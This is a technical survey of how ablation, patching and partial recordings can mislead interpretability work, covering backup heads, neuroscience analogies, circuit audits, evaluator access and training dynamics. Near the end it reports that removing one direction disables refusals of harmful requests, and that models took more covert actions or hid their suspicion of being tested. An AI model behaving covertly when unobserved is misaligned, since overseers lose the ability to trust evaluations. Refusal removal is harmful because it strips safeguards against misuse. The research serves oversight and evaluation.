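Wang's study used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three heads account for much of the increase in the right name's score. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

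Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant part by studying each part separately in the intact network. A small example is

y = q + (1 − q)·b

where q is the main part and b is the backup. A third part, n, affects nothing. In the intact network, q, b and n all equal 1. Removing b or n leaves y at 1, and small changes to either also have no effect. If q is removed, y equals b, so removing b as well takes y from 1 to 0, while removing n still changes nothing. The weights would also distinguish them, because the output reads b but not n.

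Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. For GPT-2 Small, this takes 284 runs over the test prompts instead of a search through every combination. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

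The investigator has to know in advance which heads are the main ones. The evidence is also weaker outside this well-studied case. Across four types of head, the method's scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Repair that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that ablation often removes what an opposing part was responding to, rather than making other parts do something new. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a score of 0.3. Removing the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. An experimenter could call this 70% repair, although nothing has taken over the first neuron's work.

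Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons instead of simply removing it. In their notation, a signal strength λ of 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They described a later part's contribution by

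contribution = own + γλ

where "own" does not depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later directions, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at other strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. The researchers chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

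A straight line shows that the response is gradual, but not that the part was active beforehand. The seventh unit added to the toy network earlier, F = relu(x − A), outputs 0 when A is intact. If an experimenter gradually reduces A from x to 0, F rises in a straight line from 0 to x. To tell F from an opposing part, the experimenter has to measure what each contributes in the intact network.

Opposition is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written.

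When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, some of the next layers wrote in its direction. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

### How much is restored in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with model size. They used the same name-completion task and six Pythia models, which share their training data. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name from the text, then divided the result as follows:

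fall in score = lost contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The "score" is the right name's lead over the wrong one. Suppression comes from heads that make an already likely name less likely. Removing the retrieval heads leaves these heads less to suppress, so the right name recovers some of its lead. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLP blocks.

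The researchers compared the models at an equal loss of 0.5 from the right name's lead. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the other terms restored about 0.55, so the lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, they restored only about 0.12, or a quarter of the loss. This was partly because the suppressing heads normally took about 1.1 off the lead in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so easing that suppression could restore less.

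The largest model still had useful backups. After a loss of about 0.85, its score fell by 0.58, compared with 0.88 when the researchers stopped selected backup heads from responding. Yet the attention heads' contributions rose by a net total of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in this total, but they haven't tested this.

If repair keeps shrinking as models grow, single ablations will become more informative. But these results cover only one task with a fixed set of sentence patterns, and today's leading models may behave differently from one with 12 billion parameters.

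### Waking a pathway that normal inputs never use

An intervention can also make an unused part look important. Researchers often patch a direction that combines several units, because a network may spread information across them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) warns of an "interpretability illusion" here. A patch can produce the expected change in output by switching on a normally silent pathway, using activity that itself has no effect on the output.

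Units B and C of the six-unit network can produce this illusion. B is always 0 on permitted inputs, but its outgoing weight is 1. C is 2x, but its outgoing weight is 0. Consider the direction in which B and C rise by equal amounts, and patch it from a run on x = 0.8 into a run on x = 0.3:

| | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Run on 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Run on 0.3 with the direction patched | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

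The two runs have the same value in B but differ by 1.0 in C. Patching only the shared direction splits that difference between the two units, adding 0.5 to each. The extra 0.5 in B reaches the output and raises it to exactly 0.8. In normal runs only A carries x to the output, so the result wrongly suggests that the shared direction does. Patching B and C separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch changes the output.

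In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people intuitively want to accept. They attributed the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the patches.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues suggest in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that the dispute depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to control the toy network's output can use the B and C direction, because patching it works, but that direction would mislead someone who wants to know which parts normally produce the output.

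### Keeping interventions within the natural range

No permitted input produces B's activation of 0.5. Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention pushed language models' activations outside their natural range. They also proved that swapping individual coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. For example, D1 and D2 are always equal in natural runs, but patching D1 alone leaves D1 at 2.4 and D2 at 0.9.

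One of their examples is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

u₁ = relu(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = relu(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses A if the three activations add up to more than zero. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the difference between the average A state and the average B state.

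| State | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first does so only through u₃, which never fires in a natural state.

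Such a patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the network. No natural state leads to C while that number is below 1, but the first patched state does once the number passes 0.75. Tests below 0.75 would miss this. Some unnatural states are harmless, including those that differ from natural ones only within the behavioural null space, where changes do not affect the output.

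The proposed remedy applies to methods that search for a direction to patch. These searches normally reward a direction only for producing the expected output. The remedy also penalizes the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, searching with the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and found directions that worked better on classes left out of the search.

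Grant and colleagues acknowledge that being closer to natural states doesn't guarantee that every silent pathway stays silent. An average of natural states can be unnatural. In the example above, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units zero, so the network would not choose A.

They also suggest checking whether a patch activates units that are silent in natural runs. This would catch B, but a unit that has been silent so far may just be dormant. If every test of the six-unit network used x below 0.99, forcing E to fire would look as unnatural as forcing B, although E does fire on some permitted inputs. Finding a permitted input that makes the unit fire would show that it is dormant.

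### Many explanations can pass the same test

Even interventions that stay within the natural range may support several explanations. In the backup pair, either a or b alone reproduces every output. An investigator looking for a circuit that works without the rest of the network can therefore find one and stop without finding the other.

Méloux and colleagues counted the possible explanations of a small network. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every circuit in the network by removing all the other parts, and found 85 that gave perfect results. They then looked for logical operations that matched each unit's activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

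They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for each one in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either.

To test whether some units hold an intermediate result, such as "at least one is true", an experimenter replaces that result in the algorithm with its value from another input, patches the matching units in the network with their values from the same input, and checks whether both give the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. The researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network with 100% accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

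Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer interpretations. But they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

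The number of possible matches also depends on how flexibly an investigator may translate activations into an algorithm's values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof rests on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. The translation can then act like a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would do, and selects activations that make the network give that answer.

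The researchers trained such translations for language models with random weights, which can't complete the sentences about Mary and John. The translations still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on that task. This is the flexible-probe problem again, because the translation can perform computation that the network doesn't.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but then an investigator may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough to reach perfect accuracy, so the complexity required does give some information about the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

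## What stays undetermined when only some units are recorded

Anyone with a full copy of a neural network can record or replace any of its activations, but even neuroscientists' largest recordings, of tens of thousands of neurons at once, cover only a tiny fraction of most circuits in the cortex. The unrecorded neurons can make the recorded ones look connected when they are not.

### An unseen common input

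Suppose neurons a and b are not connected, but a third neuron, h, excites both. Measured relative to their averages, the firing rates are

a = h + noise

b = h + noise

where h and the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then a and b each have a variance of 2, and their correlation is 0.5. An experimenter who also records h can subtract it from both and see that the remainders are uncorrelated. An experimenter who records only a and b might conclude that a excites b.

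In a different circuit, that conclusion would be true. There is no h, a has a variance of 2, and

b = 0.5a + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1.5. The variance of b is again 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and the correlation is again 0.5. If all these quantities follow bell curves, recordings of a and b have exactly the same statistics in both circuits, so no amount of recording can distinguish them. An intervention can. Forcing a up by 1 raises b by 0.5 on average if a excites b, and does nothing if h drives both.

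The order in which neurons fire also doesn't show whether a excites b or an unrecorded neuron h excites both. If a excites b, then b fires slightly later, but the same delay appears if the signal from h takes longer to reach b than to reach a.

Hidden neurons can also relay signals. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula for the connection measured between two recorded neurons. It is the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them that runs through hidden neurons. Each path's contribution is the product of its connection strengths and the sensitivities of the hidden neurons along it. If a excites b with strength 0.5, but also excites a hidden neuron that inhibits b, and that path contributes −0.4, the measured connection is 0.1. Without the direct connection,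 it would be −0.4.

Brinkman and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, recorded three of them, and found apparent connections between neurons that had none. They also built two circuits, with one and two hidden neurons, that gave nearly identical measurements. In a large network, the distortion caused by unrecorded neurons depends on how the strength of single connections changes with the number of neurons, N. If strength is proportional to 1/N, the distortion fades as the network grows. If it is proportional to 1/√N, as recent experiments had suggested, the distortion stays about as large as the connections themselves.

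Recording only some of a circuit's neurons can leave it unclear whether the circuit relies on feedback. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. One is a line attractor, which uses feedback to hold its activity at whatever value it has reached. The other passes signals down a long chain. The researchers fitted a standard model to each circuit, using recordings of 5% of its neurons. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors. The model fitted to the chain has far fewer units than the chain itself, so it needs feedback to hold a memory for as long.

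### False connections in complete recordings

Recording every neuron in a circuit would eliminate hidden inputs from within it, but not false connections. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a test by Das and Fiete on simulated networks of neurons arranged in a ring. They varied the strength of the connections but kept their pattern the same. When the connections were strong, as in circuits that hold memories, a wide range of methods inferred connections between neurons that were correlated but not connected, even with unlimited data from every neuron.

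A method can infer a false connection even when every relevant neuron is recorded, if the model it assumes doesn't match the real network. Suppose neuron c drives both a and b, which aren't connected to each other, and the experimenter records all three. If a and b respond to c², and c varies symmetrically around zero, the best straight line for predicting either from c is flat. A method that assumes straight-line responses therefore removes none of c's influence, so a and b still look connected, and more data would only strengthen the apparent evidence for that connection.

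As a remedy, Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) proposes suppressing the network with a simple input, then recording it before it settles. Das and Fiete expect that, with enough such data, even simple correlations could reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings.

### Neurons too quiet to notice

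A recording electrode misses many neurons within its range. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, about a hundred neurons lie close enough to a typical electrode for it to detect them, but experimenters using a single channel usually report fewer than ten. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* describes a similar gap between methods, with about 50% of neurons active in optical recordings and under 10% in electrical ones.

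The gap in the recordings exists partly because many neurons rarely fire. Experimenters used to advance an electrode through the cortex until they found a neuron that fired vigorously, which biased their samples towards active cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* cites a 2006 suggestion by Shoham and colleagues that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent. Electrodes can also damage nearby tissue or block signals, so the gap doesn't establish that figure.

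A silent neuron may just be dormant. The spike-sorting review mentions neurons that are silent in awake animals but fire under anaesthesia. In *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic was unconvinced by a later, stronger claim that most neurons never fire. Recordings can only show that a neuron did not fire under the conditions tested.

Some cells could fire right next to an electrode in the brain without producing a signal. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons*, proved that an isolated cell with a perfectly uniform membrane produces no voltage outside itself when the whole membrane fires at once. The result does not apply when the cell's ion channels are unevenly distributed or when the signal travels along the cell as a wave.

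### What a wiring map adds

Researchers now have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of some small brains and brain regions. A connectome shows which neurons connect but leaves out properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a connectome and recordings from a few neurons reveal about the rest. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the teacher's single-neuron properties. They then trained the student to match recordings of some of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers used real wiring from fruit flies, one from a larva's movement circuit and one from the system that tracks an adult's head direction.

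With only a few recorded neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons in the network. Without the connectome, the predictions failed. An abstract for an earlier talk by Beiran, on World Wide (2024), adds that the connectome is often not enough by itself, even when researchers know the network's task.

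Knowing the task can still help a great deal. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues predicted activity from a circuit's wiring and an assumption about what the circuit computes.

The teacher-student results are better than a real experiment's would be, because the student's equations have the same form as the teacher's. A model of a real brain would not match the brain exactly, and Das and Fiete's work shows how misleading such a mismatch can be.

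### How much evidence a trial provides

He and colleagues give a general rule for when an experiment can support a claim about a mechanism. In each trial, the experimenter chooses an action, such as forcing one unit on and recording two others. The information distance is the evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that makes the claim false. In symbols,

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_i w_i · KL(P_i(θ) ‖ P_i(θ′))

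Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that make the claim false or come arbitrarily close to doing so. P_i(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes of action i, and w_i is the share of trials spent on that action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and was used earlier for language models' outputs. The experimenter chooses the shares that make it easiest to rule out the alternative nearest to θ.

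If D* is zero, no amount of data can support the claim. A test that wrongly accepts false claims at most 5% of the time will accept this one at most 5% of the time too, even if it is true. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the permitted error rate. An experimenter who starts out knowing nothing about the mechanism can approach this minimum as α gets smaller, by adjusting the actions as results come in.

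If only units a and b are recorded, the information distance for the claim that a excites b is zero, because a circuit in which an unrecorded unit drives both a and b produces the same data. Forcing a's activity up and down makes the distance positive.

To see how the cost varies, suppose the claim is that b fires more than 80% of the time when an experimenter forces a on. If the true rate is 90%, the nearest rival has a rate of 80%, and the distance is

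0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.0367

With a 5% error rate, the experimenter needs at least ln(20)/0.0367 ≈ 82 trials on average. If the true rate is 81%, the gap is a tenth as large and the minimum rises to about 9,500 trials, more than a hundred times as many.

### One or two hidden units

He and his colleagues applied this to small networks of parity units, which fire when an odd number of their inputs are active, apart from random errors. In a four-unit network, they supposed that the experimenter sets the network's state and records three of the units one step later. The fourth unit's error rate affects only its own next state, which nobody records, so networks that differ only in that error rate produce identical data. Their integrated information, the measure of causal unity discussed earlier, can still differ by up to 1.13 bits.

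This limits any estimate of integrated information from such recordings. A valid 95% interval must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whichever of the two extreme values it is. The data are the same in both cases, so the interval must contain both values at least 90% of the time. Since the two values are 1.13 bits apart, the interval's average width is at least 0.9 × 1.13, or about 1.02 bits. No four-unit network can have more than 1.21 bits, so the estimate is nearly useless.

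The 1.13 bits arise only when all four units have exactly the same error rate. In two examples where the recorded units had different error rates and no units tied, the minimum width was about 0.3 bits. Recording the same three units a step later also helps, because by then the hidden unit's errors have affected them.

Longer recordings don't remove the ambiguity when two units are hidden. In a network where every unit reads all the others, the recorded units respond only to whether an odd or even number of hidden units is active. The hidden pair produces the right parity if both units are correct, or if both are wrong and their errors cancel.

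| Network | Hidden unit 1 correct | Hidden unit 2 correct | Pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 90% | 66% |
| Q | 75% | 82% | 66% |

If a unit is correct with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect unit. The hidden fidelities are 0.4 and 0.8 in P and 0.5 and 0.64 in Q, so their product is 0.32 in both. He and colleagues proved that if such a network starts from a known state, recordings of any length depend on the hidden fidelities only through their product. The recordings therefore left about a third of the integrated information undetermined.

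An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by setting hidden unit 1 to a known state, so that its errors no longer matter. The pair is then correct 90% of the time in P and 82% in Q, and the recorded units reflect the difference. This requires controlling one hidden unit but not recording either of them. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* (2023) develops a similar approach in neuroscience, using stimulation to infer the connections of neurons that rarely fire by themselves.

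### Certifying that a few heads are enough

He and colleagues also audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on completing sentences with the right name, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with those from a second prompt that had a different correct answer. They counted the set as sufficient if this made the model prefer the second prompt's answer more than, say, 90% of the time.

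Before each audit, the researchers registered a claim that no more than a given number of heads would be enough, the candidate sets they had found, and a prediction of how many interventions the audit would take. They then tested the claim on new prompts until the evidence reached the 5% error level. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the registered 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

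Testing on new prompts matters because a search through many sets can find one that did well by luck. In tests on six GPT-2 models, the researchers tried the common practice of estimating every candidate set's success rate on one batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set passed. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The researchers' own method accepted no such false claims in 3,600 audits.

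With the same method, 120 to 200 interventions were enough in five models to certify that removing some single direction from the residual stream stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. After the removal, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. This shows that the refusals depend on that direction, but they may depend on others too.

### Why it costs more to show that nothing is there

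One example can establish that some set of three heads is enough, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. The table shows how much work it takes to check three claims about how the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 336 heads, recalls capitals.

| Claim, at a 90% threshold | Candidates to rule out | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads is enough | None | 100 |
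| No single head is enough | 336 | 800 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 56,280 | 114,148 |

Ruling out each pair took only about two interventions. A pair that works at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so two failures are strong evidence against it. Testing many pairs doesn't require a stricter standard for each one. If the claim that no pair is enough is false, then some particular pair is enough, and the investigator can accept the claim only by wrongly ruling out that pair.

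All 118 universal claims tested by He and colleagues passed, but those claims covered only single heads and pairs of heads. Ruling out every set of three heads in this model would take about 12.5 million interventions, at two per set, and there are about 4 × 10^18 sets of ten.

The claim that a network has no hidden component is universal, so a single component that matters on a single input refutes it. To prove the claim, an investigator would have to rule out every set of units and each of the infinitely many directions in activation space.

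The investigator would also have to cover every input. Suppose the claim is that a component never fires. A rival mechanism in which it fires on a fraction p of random inputs is at a distance of −ln(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. Ruling out that rival at the 5% level therefore takes about 3/p tests, as in the earlier calculation for rare triggers. But the claim has rivals with p as close to zero as we like, so the information distance is zero and no number of random tests can establish the claim.

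If there are finitely many inputs, p can't be arbitrarily small, but a language model has so many possible prompts that this helps little in practice. Knowing the weights can help rule out rivals without testing them, as the interval bound did for unit B of the six-unit network.

### What outside evaluators could measure in 2026

These methods require access that outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators usually had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

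The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they think correspond to standards named in the code.

| Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
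| Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with AVERI in May 2026, argues that state-of-the-art access should already include activations. Its main reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's written reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. The researchers had to edit the reasoning, which ordinary black-box access would not have allowed. In 6.5% of cases, Anthropic's probes and activation-to-text tools found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so, while the model stated its suspicion in 0.8%.

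Apollo Research also asks companies to let outsiders alter a model's activations whenever the company's own evaluators have done so. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI give some organisations deeper access, but most evaluators still depend on what a company chooses to expose.

Companies' main objection is that internal access could reveal trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes running evaluations on protected hardware, through an interface that returns selected internal signals but not the weights. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared definitions of access levels and says security concerns should not impede evaluations critical for safety.

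If such an interface left out some activations, an evaluator would face the same problem as a neuroscientist who can record only some neurons. Judging by the parity networks, an evaluator who could change the missing activations might resolve some ambiguities without ever seeing those activations. Many claims about circuits would also be practical to test, since testing them took only a few hundred interventions in the audits. Even with unrestricted access, the evaluator could not rule out every hidden component.

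## Whether training produces parts that affect nothing

Since no audit can rule out every hidden component, it matters how likely ordinary training is to produce one. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors in the output, so it has no basis for developing a component that never affects the output. Elaborate inert components are therefore unlikely, although trained networks do contain idle parts.

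### How a unit learns

Take one hidden ReLU unit in a network with a single output y:

h = relu(w·x + b)

y = v·h + everything else

Here w stands for the unit's incoming weights and v for its outgoing weight. On each training example the error e is y minus the correct answer, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. The gradient for a weight is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. The gradients are

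gradient for v = average of e·h

gradient for w = average of e·v·x, with zero for examples on which the unit does not fire

Unit C of the six-unit network fires, but its outgoing weight v is 0. Suppose an engineer retrains the network to output 1.5x instead of x, using inputs below 0.99. The error starts at −0.5x and C's activation is 2x, so the gradient for v is the average of −x², or about −0.33. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises v from 0 to 0.033. C's incoming weight doesn't change in that step because its gradient is multiplied by v, but it can change from the second step on. The D pair would also start to affect the output, because its outgoing weights, 1 and −1, have the same gradient, so both rise and their effects no longer cancel.

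A component that has no effect on a network's output at first can still learn. Engineers rely on this when they adapt language models with LoRA, which trains pairs of small matrices alongside the original weights. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) explains that they usually start one matrix in each pair at random values and the other at zero, so the pair initially has no effect. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) explains that output weights can also learn when they start at zero.

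An active unit can continue to have no effect on the output if e·h averages zero. This happens if the network already gives the right answers, or if the unit's activity is unrelated to the remaining errors. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, so the average is rarely exactly zero and v drifts a little.

A unit that never fires, such as B, gets no gradient from the loss. Its h is always zero, so no example contributes to the gradient for w. *The staircase property* (2021) proves this for the unit's outgoing weight, so a training procedure that also penalises large weights sets that weight to zero. In a deep network, such a unit can still start firing if earlier layers change its input.

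An experiment on sparse autoencoders shows how much the missing gradient matters. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an average of 2,713 of an autoencoder's 9,216 features never fired. When the researchers added a second loss that trained these silent features to reproduce whatever the others had missed, the number fell to 38.

Now suppose that a thousand earlier units feed only into C. The gradient for each of their weights includes C's outgoing weight, v, as a factor, so training can't improve any of them while v is zero. The same is true if C never fires. An elaborate mechanism needs many weights that work together, and training can't build one that feeds only into a unit that never fires or whose outgoing weight stays at zero.

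Training does not always put unread units to use. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes adding units with outgoing weights of zero to a partly trained network, under a penalty that favoured fewer connections. The new connections increased the penalty before they could reduce any errors, and training eliminated all the new units. Giving the new units random outgoing weights instead solved the problem.

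Incoming weights can also start at zero. *GradMax* (2022) adds units this way without changing the output, and sets their outgoing weights to make the gradients as large as possible. If both sets of weights are zero, neither gets a gradient. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that many units are close to this state early in training. But a unit whose weights are all zero computes nothing, so it can't contain a hidden computation.

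### How fast unused weights shrink

Most large models are also trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, a paper on training methods, use a rule of this form:

new w = w − ηλw − η·(step based on the gradient)

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If a weight gets no gradient, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, that is 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps the weight is at

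0.99997^100,000 ≈ 0.05

or 5% of its original size.

This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the run, the weight keeps about 22% of its size. The calculation also assumes "decoupled" decay, in which the optimizer subtracts ηλw directly from the weight. If the decay were part of the gradient, many optimizers would rescale it and the weight would shrink at a different speed.

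Weight decay also weakens components that are dormant throughout training. If no training input were above 0.99, unit E would get no gradient. Once decay had shrunk its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight to 5% of their original values, its contribution at x = 1 would have fallen from 1 to 0.0025.

Unused weights shrink less in shorter training runs. Dewulf and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens in batches of 4 million, which takes only 25,000 steps. At the learning rate and weight decay used above, an unused weight would keep 47% of its size after that many steps.

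### Memorised answers that fade

Researchers have watched one kind of circuit fade as another replaced it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

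The final network turned each number into waves at five frequencies and combined them, a method that works for any sum. To measure how much the network still relied on memory during training, Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies from its outputs and calculated the loss on the training sums. A network that had only memorised the answers would still do well without them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 this loss rose, although the network's ordinary performance hardly changed, so the network was already relying more on the general method. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 the weights shrank sharply and performance on unseen sums improved.

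*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains why weight decay favours the general circuit over the memorising one. Both can fit the training examples, but the general circuit needs smaller weights to produce equally strong outputs. Once the general circuit works, the memorising circuit adds to the total weight without reducing the loss much. Nanda's networks did not learn the general circuit without weight decay or some other penalty.

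Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on similar arithmetic in 384 configurations. A formula fitted to the results implies that doubling the weight decay shortens the time networks take to reach the general solution by about 36%, though the fit was only moderately good.

These experiments used much stronger decay than the earlier calculation assumed. Nanda's settings shrink an unused weight by 0.1% per step, so it falls to 1% of its starting size over the 4,600 steps of the last phase. The same shrinkage would take about 153,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. Leftovers could therefore last much longer in a large language model.

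Some evidence suggests that features in real language models gain and lose influence during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared snapshots of three models with about a billion parameters each. They used a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several snapshots, then estimated each feature's effect on whether the model matched verbs to their subjects. In one model, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its combined effect across three snapshots at 1 billion tokens of training, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for compound nouns had an effect only at 4 billion. These percentages compare a feature's effect at different times on a single task, so a feature that fades on this measure may still be useful for something else.

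### What can survive without affecting the output

Training may stop before decay has removed an old mechanism. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, calls such leftovers vestigial. Saphra's example is image-classifier neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The classifiers did better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential.

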